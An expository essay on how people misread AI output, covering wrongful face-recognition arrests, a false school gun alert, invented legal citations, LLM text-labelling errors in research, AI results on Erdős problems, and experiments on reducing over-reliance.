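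Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* quotes an amended complaint on behalf of a man named Killinger, who was arrested in Reno, Nevada. According to the complaint, the arresting officer testified under oath in January 2026 that an arrest based on face-recognition software required corroboration, that there had been none, and that the arrest should never have happened. This is stronger evidence than a plaintiff's own account, although the summary of the testimony comes from the plaintiff's lawyers. ID Tech notes that the city of Fargo, North Dakota, also faces a lawsuit over an arrest linked to a face match.

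The ACLU knows of at least fifteen people, including Dillon, whom American police have wrongly arrested because of a mistaken face match, according to Recording Law's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest* (2026). The fourteenth, Kimberlee Williams, spent six months in jail. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* says her ordeal began in June 2021 and accuses police in Maryland of hiding the face match from the court when they applied for a warrant.

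The number has probably grown since Dillon sued. In September, Payne (2026) reported in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* that Jacksonville officers had arrested another innocent man, a 38-year-old the article calls Nick. The case cost him $45,000, and he lost contact with his daughter for a time because a court ordered them to live apart. A judge later ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been erased survived.

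### A crisp packet and a cancelled alert

In the cases so far, people skipped the check that would have caught the error or, at best, did only part of it. At a high school near Baltimore, staff did the right check within minutes, but armed police still came.

On the evening of 20 October 2025, gun-detection software from the company Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old student on Kenwood High School's cameras. He was outside with friends after football practice and had been holding an empty crisp packet. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image, thought it showed a gun, and passed it to the Baltimore County school system's safety team. The safety team saw that there was no weapon and cancelled the alert.

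The principal had received the alert but had not seen the cancellation. She told the school's police officer, who called the local precinct for support. Several cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at the student, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him, and found nothing. They then showed him the picture that had caused the alarm.

Omnilert expressed regret but said its process had worked as intended. The school superintendent also defended the system, saying its purpose is to raise an alert for people to check. This defense has some merit, because even a sensible system of this kind will produce false alarms. A missed gun in a school could be catastrophic, while checking a picture takes a few seconds. If missing a gun is 999 times as bad as a needless check, the system should send an alert whenever the probability of a gun is at least 1 in 1,000. Alerts that only just meet that threshold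 will be false 999 times in 1,000.

But that threshold is right only for deciding whether to look. Sending armed officers to confront a teenager can get someone killed, so it calls for a much higher probability. The defence works for the software and the safety team separately, but not for the whole arrangement, in which the alert could reach the police without the correction.

The information also seemed to become more certain as it passed from person to person. Software had flagged a shape in an image, but by the time the precinct heard about it, a school principal was reporting a possible weapon, which any officer would take more seriously. This could happen without anyone exaggerating, because each person passed on the conclusion without the picture, or without the news that someone had already looked at it and found no gun.

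### Invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions. A language model can write a citation to a case that never existed, complete with the parties' names, a court, a year and a page number. The reader assumes the software found the case. Readers can check whether it exists by looking it up, which usually takes minutes.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains the best-known list of court cases involving material invented by AI. According to his *AI Hallucination Cases*, the list covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It doesn't attempt to cover every false citation that people file. The list had 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. By 10 October 2026 it had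 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal-software company.

The penalties vary a good deal. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that in 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts found "inaccurate and fictitious" citations in three filings by a California lawyer in an insurance dispute. The judge barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Another judge, quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), imposed a $1,000 fine and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice.

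A court filing, like a police report, can have several readers. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities, but imposed sanctions of $3,000 on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer on the case, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. It is common to receive a document, as he did, from colleagues who appear to have done the research, with little time to redo it.

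Some readers may not realise that they are using AI. In November 2026 two High Court judges in England criticised a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, for citing a case that did not exist, and called her explanation "unsatisfactory". *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report which suggests that the citation came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. People who type a question into a search engine may expect a list of documents but get an AI-written answer above it. West Midlands Police apparently made much the same mistake with Copilot.

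Legal research tools that look up real documents before answering reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and others in which such tools hallucinated 17 to 33% of the time. These errors include wrong descriptions of real cases, which are harder to catch than invented cases because a search will find the case. If a lawyer takes ten answers from a tool that errs 17% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one answer is wrong is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Even if each error took only an hour to fix, a check that always found it would be worth up to ten minutes per answer.

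An argument can be right even when a citation supporting it is false. The judge who imposed the three-hour course still granted part of what the lawyer had asked for, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite citing invented cases because they were right on the merits. But the other side and the court have to spend time searching for cases that don't exist. In a January 2026 ruling that AFP also describes, Judge Linda Kevins of New York said that invented cases can damage the reputation of the real judges named in them.

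Australia's employment department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the review, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, including a book credited to a law professor he knew of, on a subject outside her field. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, GPT-4o, for part of the work, and in October 2025 it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

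Deloitte didn't publicly attribute the errors to the model, although invented books and quotations are typical model errors. The department maintained that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since a recommendation can rest on interviews and tests of the system instead of the academic literature, but it is weak reassurance. A client pays for a review largely because it can't judge the subject itself, so it relies on signs that the work was careful, such as the references. Rudge could spot a suspicious title because he knew the field. The department's staff could have caught the invented title by looking up the references, but they had hired Deloitte partly to avoid doing the research.

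### Why these cases give no error rate

Charlotin's list grew about seventeenfold in 17 months. People may have become more careless, but it may also be that more of them used AI, that judges and opposing lawyers learned to look for invented cases, or that courts wrote more decisions about them. The list isn't enough to tell which of these explains the growth, because it leaves out the filings in which somebody used AI and nothing went wrong.

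The rate of wrongful arrests can't be calculated either without knowing how many arrests American police have made after a face match. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of the total if police had made 1,500, but 0.01% if they had made 150,000. Even with the total, the rate would be a minimum, because the fifteen are only the known cases.

Those cases are probably unusual too. Osorio could show that he wasn't at the bank, and Dillon lived hundreds of miles from the restaurant. Someone who lived nearby and had spent the evening alone would find it much harder to convince anybody of the same mistake. A defendant might also plead guilty to a lesser charge, or never learn that a face search had led the police to them. Williams could easily never have learned about the search in her case, if her lawyers are right about what the police concealed. The known cases may therefore make the errors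 look more obvious than they usually are.

Counts also depend on what the compiler is looking for. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026, but the Bureau was counting cases of undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a barrister in a dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on an invented ruling. In another, a police officer gave Copilot transcripts of interviews with a mother and asked for a victim statement that would secure the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence. The second case is disturbing, but nobody in it mistook a false statement for a true one, so a count that includes both is a poor measure of how often people misread AI.

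Incident lists rarely include cases where people wrongly rejected a correct output. When a detective ignores a correct match, the crime goes unsolved but nobody sues, and when a lawyer distrusts a sound precedent and leaves it out, the filing doesn't show the omission. Someone who relied only on these lists would conclude that people nearly always trust AI too much, although Almog's freelancers lost accuracy by trusting it too little.

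The sources differ in reliability too. A complaint gives only one side's case, and many lawsuits settle before a court decides what happened. Cooke's letter is better evidence, because his inspectors interviewed 20 people and examined about 200 documents, including some from the Dutch police, and he wasn't trying to win a case. He still calls his views preliminary, and his list of errors shows that a failure involving AI might have happened even without it.

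The table's entries for Osorio and Dillon are based on the plaintiffs' allegations about what the police believed and what they could have checked.

| Case | What the system put out | What the reader took it to mean | Check available | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police, 2025 | A sentence about a match with West Ham | A fact found by an internet search | A fixture list; the force's intelligence unit | An inaccurate report after the ban had been advised; the chief constable's apology and retirement |
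| *Osorio v. Kilmer*, Kentucky | A face match | An identification of the suspect | Finding out where Osorio was at the time | Jail; dropped charges; a lawsuit that a judge has allowed to proceed |
| Dillon, Florida | A face match with 93% similarity | An identification, which a line-up seemed to confirm | Licence-plate records; his home address; his physical features | Arrest; a lawsuit |
| Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, 2025 | An alert for a possible gun | A student with a weapon | The safety team's review, which had already cancelled the alert | Police handcuffed and searched a 16-year-old at gunpoint |
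| Insurance dispute, Massachusetts, 2026 | Citations to fictitious cases | Real precedents | Looking up each case | The lawyer's removal from the case; costs of up to $10,000 |
| Deloitte, Australia, 2025 | Probably the invented references and quotation | Real sources | Looking up the books and the judgment | A corrected review; a partial refund |

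## How does machine output become a research finding?

Researchers use AI to sort thousands of texts, outline cells in microscope images and prove theorems. Like police officers and lawyers, they have to decide what the results mean. But researchers also publish their readings, and other people build on them, so one mistaken reading can spread a long way.

### Naming a pattern

Some software finds patterns that a person then has to name. A *topic model*, for example, finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. It outputs each group, or topic, as a list of words with probabilities. A historian who sees "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting" might name the topic "art" and, based on that name, report that newspapers wrote more about art in some years than in others.

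*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) tested whether people could see a common theme in a topic's most probable words. In its *word-intrusion* task, people looked for an "intruder" among six shuffled words. Five were the topic's most probable words, and the intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another. Most people quickly find the intruder in "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", because the other five are animals. In "car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire" nothing stands out, so people guess. A topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, which would be about one in six if everyone guessed.

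The 2009 paper "Reading Tea Leaves" tested three kinds of topic model on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with eight people doing each task. In one task, people saw five words from a topic and one intruder from outside it, and tried to pick the intruder. One newspaper topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people picked "taxis", although the model had put it in the topic. A researcher reading that list might well have called it "politics", overlooked the odd word, and counted some articles about taxis as political news.

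The usual statistical test of a topic model is how well it predicts the words in documents it hasn't seen. The correlated topic model, the most elaborate of the three models compared, did best on most of these tests. With 100 topics on Wikipedia, it ranked the words that appeared in new articles 880th on average out of a vocabulary of 15,273, compared with 936th for the next-best model. But people had the most trouble spotting an unrelated word inserted among the words of its topics. A researcher who chose a model by its predictions could therefore end up with topics that were harder to interpret.

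This may be partly an effect of the test. Chang and colleagues point out that the correlated model finds related topics, so an intruder from a related topic may be harder to spot. The test can also show only that people can see a theme, not that it is the right one for a research question. According to *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), researchers have rarely, if ever, run word-intrusion tests on specialist texts, partly because paying participants is expensive. Someone who studies medical notes or patents can't assume that results from newspapers and encyclopedias apply.

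### Labelling texts with a language model

With an LLM, researchers can choose the categories themselves. A political scientist might ask an LLM to label each sentence of a party manifesto as economically left-wing or right-wing, then test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. The wording of the request can determine the result of that test.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two parties is more hostile online, and has 1,000 posts from each. If the researcher asks an LLM whether each post is insulting, it marks only open insults, but if the question is whether each post is hostile towards anyone, it also marks sarcastic jibes.

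| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with open insults | 150 | 250 |
| Posts with sarcastic jibes | 200 | 50 |
| Other posts | 650 | 700 |
| *Share marked with the "insulting" prompt* | 15% | 25% |
| *Share marked with the "hostile" prompt* | 35% | 30% |

With the first prompt, Party B is more hostile by ten percentage points, but with the second, Party A is more hostile by five. Both differences are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning gaps this large would arise by chance less than one time in 20 if the parties were equally hostile. A researcher who tried only one prompt would see no sign that the other gave the opposite result.

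Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such choices lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, had 18 LLMs do them with at least five prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each set of LLM labels. A conclusion was wrong if the LLM's labels gave a significant difference where the human labels gave none (a false positive), missed a difference, or reversed one. The overall risk of error is

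risk = (false-positive rate + miss rate + reversal rate) / 2

The sum is halved because the first rate applies to hypotheses where there is no real difference, and the other two apply to hypotheses where there is one. For GPT-4o, the best model, the result was (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2, or about 31%. For the smallest models it was about 50%, only slightly better than the 53% from labelling texts at random. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

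These figures don't mean that a third of published findings based on LLM labels are wrong, because the formula gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference, and researchers may test more of one kind. About half of the hypotheses compared texts in ways the original data did not suggest, such as by whether they contained a certain keyword. Some errors were small changes that happened to cross the 5% line. Errors were most common near that line but also occurred well away from it. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes. But size alone brought diminishing returns, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama still had a risk of 32%, compared with 37% for the 8-billion version.

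Accurate labels don't guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, labels that scored 96% on a standard measure of accuracy still led to a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion. Labelling mistakes can distort a comparison when they affect one group more than the other. Suppose about a quarter of all posts are hostile and an LLM wrongly marks an extra 3% of one party's posts as hostile. With 100 posts per party, the difference between the parties varies by about six points through chance alone, so the bias would usually go unnoticed. With 10,000 posts per party, chance variation falls to about 0.6 points but the bias stays the same size, so it would look like overwhelming evidence of a real difference.

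A few human labels can protect against false positives better than a huge number of LLM labels. Baumann and colleagues found a false-positive rate of around 10% with 100 human labels, compared with 30 to 38% when they mixed human and LLM labels without correction. Using 1,000 human labels and no LLM reduced the overall risk to about 20%, which was lower on average than with any method that included an LLM. Statistical corrections, which use a human-labelled sample to estimate and remove the LLM's bias, could bring false positives down to the normal 5%, but they increased the rate at which researchers missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. Using the human labels to choose the best LLM reduced the overall risk by only about four points compared with always using GPT-4o.

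A dishonest researcher could try different models and prompts until one gave the desired result. For about 70% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a false positive, even among the seven best models. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts before they see any results, and report every combination they try. Readers can't tell from a single result whether another reasonable choice would have changed it, just as they can't tell from one applicant's score whether an equally accurate model would have given a different one.

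### Solutions that already existed

In October 2025, an executive misdescribed a correct AI output. Paul Erdős, a mathematician who died in 1996, left thousands of problems scattered through his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one "open" or "solved". Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the open ones and told it to search the internet for solutions. In their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), they report that it located published solutions to ten.

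The output was a set of references, with some explanation of how they answered the problems. Many of the references would have been hard to find any other way. One solution was in a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. Another paper proved a more general result than the problem required and never mentioned Erdős.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the description changed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI first praised GPT-5's literature search and wrote that it had "solved" one problem, in quotation marks, by discovering that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke then wrote about ten problems that were "listed as open". Finally Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Sellke's phrase was true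 of the website, but Weil's was false. As The Decoder reports, Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. "Found solutions" can mean either looking them up or working them out, but the dates on the papers would have settled which it was.

Researchers can also mistake an old proof for a new one when the AI doesn't cite its source. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* includes an account by Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who asked GPT-5 about a kind of error-correcting code. After several faulty arguments, it gave a correct proof of one half of the answer, and they worked out the other half themselves. They were excited to have settled a question that had interested them for years, but then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the whole result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's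 proof was the same as his.

### When a computer can check the proof

AI has since solved problems that really were open. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when there are n points on a plane. Erdős thought that the largest possible number, U(n), satisfied

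U(n) ≤ n^(1+o(1))

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows. The number of pairs would then grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than this allows. Nine mathematicians confirmed and discussed the result in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026). On 1 August OpenAI followed with results on ten more open problems. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), all ten came with proofs for Lean, a computer program that checks every step.

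When Lean accepts a proof, readers don't have to judge from the wording whether the argument holds. But, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out, Lean only checks the proof against the statement someone has entered. It can't establish that the statement matches the intended problem or that the result is new.

Erdős Problem 728 shows why the exact statement of a problem matters. It asks whether there are whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where a! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to a. Both a and b must be larger than a certain fraction of n, and a + b must exceed n by a certain amount. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) explains that the published wording left out an upper limit on how far a + b can exceed n, which makes the problem trivial. If a and b both equal n, for example, the two products are identical, so one divides the other. A computer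 would accept that proof, although mathematicians would not consider the problem solved.

In January 2026 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve one version of Problem 728. People on Bloom's website then worked out which version Erdős had probably meant, and the model extended its argument to that version. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) credits the AI with the solution, but people had to decide what counted as a solution. They also searched for earlier solutions and found none. Barreto had reason to be careful, because days earlier he had announced an AI solution to Problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in 1977.

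Even careful researchers can disagree about which results are new. In one study, a team led by Google DeepMind used AI on 700 problems marked "open" and addressed 13 of them. *From Solvers to Research* counts five apparently new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) counts four new solutions and nine existing ones.

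### Do scientists understand less than they think?

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. People rely on others' knowledge and easily mistake it for their own. In experiments they describe, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon felt they understood it better themselves, although nobody had explained it to them. People who searched the internet for explanations also overestimated what they knew. Messeri and Crockett expect AI to have the same effect on scientists, because it seems objective and produces simple, numerical answers. A scientist whose model predicts something with 97% accuracy may feel able to explain it, even if the model provides little information about the cause.

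They also describe two illusions that could affect whole fields and, they fear, lead to a science in which "we produce more but understand less". Scientists may think they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI is good at testing. They may also think that AI has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

A percentage based on 10,000 LLM labels may depend on a choice between two prompts that the published paper never mentions, though the figure looks objective. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using LLMs to label texts and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions. 48 of those 85 did not address validating the model. These counts are evidence of careless advice, but they don't measure how well the researchers thought they understood their results.

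In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Timothy Gowers, a leading mathematician, describes asking GPT-5 whether a certain set of functions had a property he needed. GPT-5's answer was no, with a family of functions as a counterexample. Gowers accepted the counterexample, but it was wrong because the functions had to share a single upper bound and those in the family didn't. He began to doubt the answer only while writing an account of the episode. So even an expert in his own field can think he understands an AI's argument when he doesn't, but ordinary scholarly work, in this case explaining the argument to others, can expose the mistake.

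Most of Messeri and Crockett's evidence about people overestimating what they know comes from students and members of the public. They acknowledge that researchers still need to study how expertise affects the risk. The puzzle and film experiments don't settle this either. Access to AI made people in those experiments more confident whether or not the AI was right, but being sure of an answer is different from believing that one could explain it.

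One reply is that scientists have always used instruments and results they don't fully understand. A biologist can use a microscope without knowing much optics. Scientists can also check a sample of an AI's work, as Vaccaro and colleagues did when AI agents carried out most of their meta-analysis. Messeri and Crockett would accept much of this. They don't oppose using AI, and they consider the risk low when scientists use it for tasks they could do themselves. They worry about scientists who don't realise how little they understand, and a habit of relying on instruments doesn't prevent that.

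A stronger reply is that AI can increase understanding. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, which they could hardly have done without understanding the first proof. AI also led mathematicians to consider a possibility they had largely dismissed, since most of them had believed the unit distance conjecture.

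Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human will ever read, in which AI has written the proof, checked it and produced the text. By contrast, Wouter van Doorn, who does mathematics outside his job in customer service, takes ideas from an LLM and works on them until he can simplify and generalise them. AI can therefore produce more understanding or only more papers, depending on whether somebody does that work. There are also signs that the choice of problems is narrowing. Erdős problems have attracted AI companies partly because LLMs do well in the relevant areas of mathematics, and partly because Bloom's list is a convenient test. But that doesn't show that mathematicians mistake these problems for the whole of their subject.

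People may also rely on AI that they know they don't understand. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marai's group, which makes visual displays of biological data, began using a program called bin2cell in 2024. The program outlines individual cells, which is called *cell segmentation*. If it merges two neighbouring cells, every later count or measurement that relies on the outlines will be wrong. The group had not checked the program's credentials or whether anyone had validated it. They write that they trust it, arguably, because it does something they need and does it reasonably well.

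The group reports no errors, but the case is good evidence that researchers adopt tools without checking them. It doesn't fit Messeri and Crockett's explanation very well, because the group knew what it hadn't checked and described the decision in an article about relying too much on AI. So making scientists aware of the risk may not be enough. The group could get a better idea of how reliable the program's cell counts are by comparing its outlines with hand-drawn ones on some of the group's own images, even if nobody in the group learned how the program works.

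## What makes people read machine output more accurately?

A warning that an AI makes mistakes should lead people to reject more of its wrong answers, but they may also reject more of its right ones. A test of any remedy therefore needs to measure both how many fewer wrong answers people accept and how many more right answers they reject.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and a reader accepts or overrules each answer. For simplicity, assume that whenever the reader overrules a wrong answer, they find the right one.

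| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reader's score if the AI gets 80 right | Reader's score if the AI gets 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90% | 70% | 78 | 60 |
| Remedy that makes readers suspicious of everything | 70% | 40% | 68 | 65 |
| Remedy that helps readers spot errors | 90% | 40% | 84 | 75 |

When the AI gets 80 out of 100 answers right, the suspicious reader corrects 12 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 6, but rejects 24 right ones instead of 8. The score drops by ten points, although over-reliance has fallen sharply. If the AI gets only 50 right, the same suspicion raises the score by five points. Experimenters often make half of the AI's answers wrong, so a remedy that raises scores in their studies can lower them when the AI is more accurate.

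The break-even rule for overruling an AI also works for remedies. If a is the share of answers the AI gets right, a remedy improves accuracy only if

(rise in wrong answers overruled) / (rise in right answers overruled) > a / (1 − a)

where both rises are in percentage points. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 4, and the suspicious reader's is 30 ÷ 20, or 1.5. Payment with feedback passed easily in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, because people overruled more wrong answers and fewer right ones. Many remedies don't. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and counted seven in which the researchers' intervention helped, five in which it made things worse and six with no clear effect.

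### A warning for each case

Sun divides remedies into those that push people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Qazi and colleagues, who had earlier found that flawed chatbot advice misled doctors even after 20 hours of AI training, recently tested whether information about reliability helps. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also got a *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to decide.

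The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets at the top of the panel and a traffic light next to each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average set the light's color. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

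Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial's abstract gives only this combined figure for all six cases, not separate effects for right and wrong advice. If the nudge did nothing on the three cases with right advice, it added about 15 points on the three with wrong advice. But a gain of 20 points with wrong advice and a loss of 5 with right advice would produce almost the same average. With a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the first pattern would raise scores by a little under one point, while the second would lower them by nearly four.

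The errors in the trial may also have been easier for the traffic light to flag than those in a hospital, because people had planted them and the three models had a fair chance of noticing them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, GPT-5.1 is likely to rate it as correct, and the other two models may too, just as ten similar face matchers sometimes agreed on the wrong face. The light would then be green or orange when the physician most needed red. A trial using the chatbot's natural errors would show whether this happens. Even so, a warning about a particular case is better than a general one, because it gives physicians a reason to doubt some recommendations more than others.

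### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* makes people think before they see or accept advice. The method comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or "diagnostic time-out" prompts a doctor to question a first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on AI advice with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

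In the ordinary versions, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing versions, people had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. These three versions did not differ significantly from one another. The next table gives the results for picking the ingredient. The third row is calculated from the others.

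| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing greatly reduced over-reliance but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. People's accuracy rose by 19 points when the AI was wrong and fell by about 5 when it was right. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, the gain had to be more than three times the loss to raise overall accuracy, and it was just under four times. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, their overall accuracy would have fallen by between two and three points. Forcing also removed only part of the harm, since people without any AI were right nearly twice as often as people with forcing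 on the questions that the AI got wrong.

People rated the forcing versions as more complex, and those who trusted the AI less and liked it less tended to do better when it was wrong. A company that chose between designs by asking its users would probably pick a worse one. Buçinca and colleagues also found larger gains among people who enjoy mental effort than among those who enjoy it less. The difference was clearest for the full task, which included choosing the substitute. For picking the ingredient, the two groups gained similar amounts when the AI was wrong, 21 and 17 points.

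A *partial explanation* is a milder form of forcing that leaves out some of the AI's reasoning, so the reader has to fill it in. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but they accepted the fewest with a full one.

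The effort needed to check an answer may explain why full explanations did well here and badly in many other experiments. Anyone can check a proposed path by adding up a few numbers, if the explanation lists them. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, which reports five studies with 731 people, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found that over-reliance depended on how hard the task and the explanation were, and on how much money was at stake. They suggest that explanations often fail because they don't make the answer easier to verify. On this account, people who accept a wrong answer may have judged that checking it was too much work, and a forced pause doesn't make checking easier.

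Researchers have also extended cognitive forcing from short answers to long documents. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the final review, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The assumptions group missed the fewest errors and the what-if group missed the most, and the only significant difference in over-reliance was between these two groups. The assumptions group did not do significantly better than people who got no questions, so the paper's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" holds only in comparison with the what-if question.

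The paper's statistical model contradicts its raw results. In the raw results, the assumptions group gave accurate feedback more often than the group with no questions. After adjusting for differences between participants and tasks, the model estimates that the assumptions group's odds of accurate feedback were less than half those of the other group. Tasks with errors also look harder in the raw results but easier in the model. The model's outcome may have been coded backwards, which would explain both reversals and mean that the assumptions question helped a good deal. Until someone checks the data, the experiment is weak evidence either way. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a remedy by its popularity.

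Seeing a second model disagree can also make readers less likely to over-rely on the first. *Dissenting Explanations* tested this with equally accurate models. When people trying to spot fake reviews saw an explanation from a model that disagreed with the first one, they over-relied less, and their overall accuracy did not fall. If accuracy only stayed level, though, they must have lost about as many right answers as they gained, as nearly happened in Buçinca's meal study.

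Forcing can also make automation bias worse, according to research cited in *Who Does What?*, which also mentions the "alert fatigue" of physicians who see too many warnings. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* questions the theory behind forcing. People learned more about a subject when they saw only an explanation and had to reach the answer themselves, but the link between mental effort and over-reliance was more complicated than researchers had assumed.

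### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot's wording can reduce misreading as well as cause it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave medical questions to 404 people, some of whom saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers used first-person hedges such as the one in the title, people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. The wrong answers they avoided therefore outnumbered any right ones they rejected. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This suggests that first-person hedges work better but doesn't establish it, because the difference between the two effects may not itself be significant.

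Hedging every answer would be like the general suspicion in the first table. To be useful, hedges have to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones, as they did when Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's internal confidence. In an experiment by Kim and others, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), the 308 participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, a clue that developers don't have to add. A reader who looks for contradictions in a chatbot's reasons may catch some errors, though a wrong answer can also come with consistent reasons.

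### Learning from the AI's confidence

People might learn how sure to be of their own judgments from an AI that shows a probability with each answer. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices, who looked at pictures of white blood cells and judged how likely each was to show a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the correct answer after each. They then practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, and finally judged new cells without the AI or feedback.

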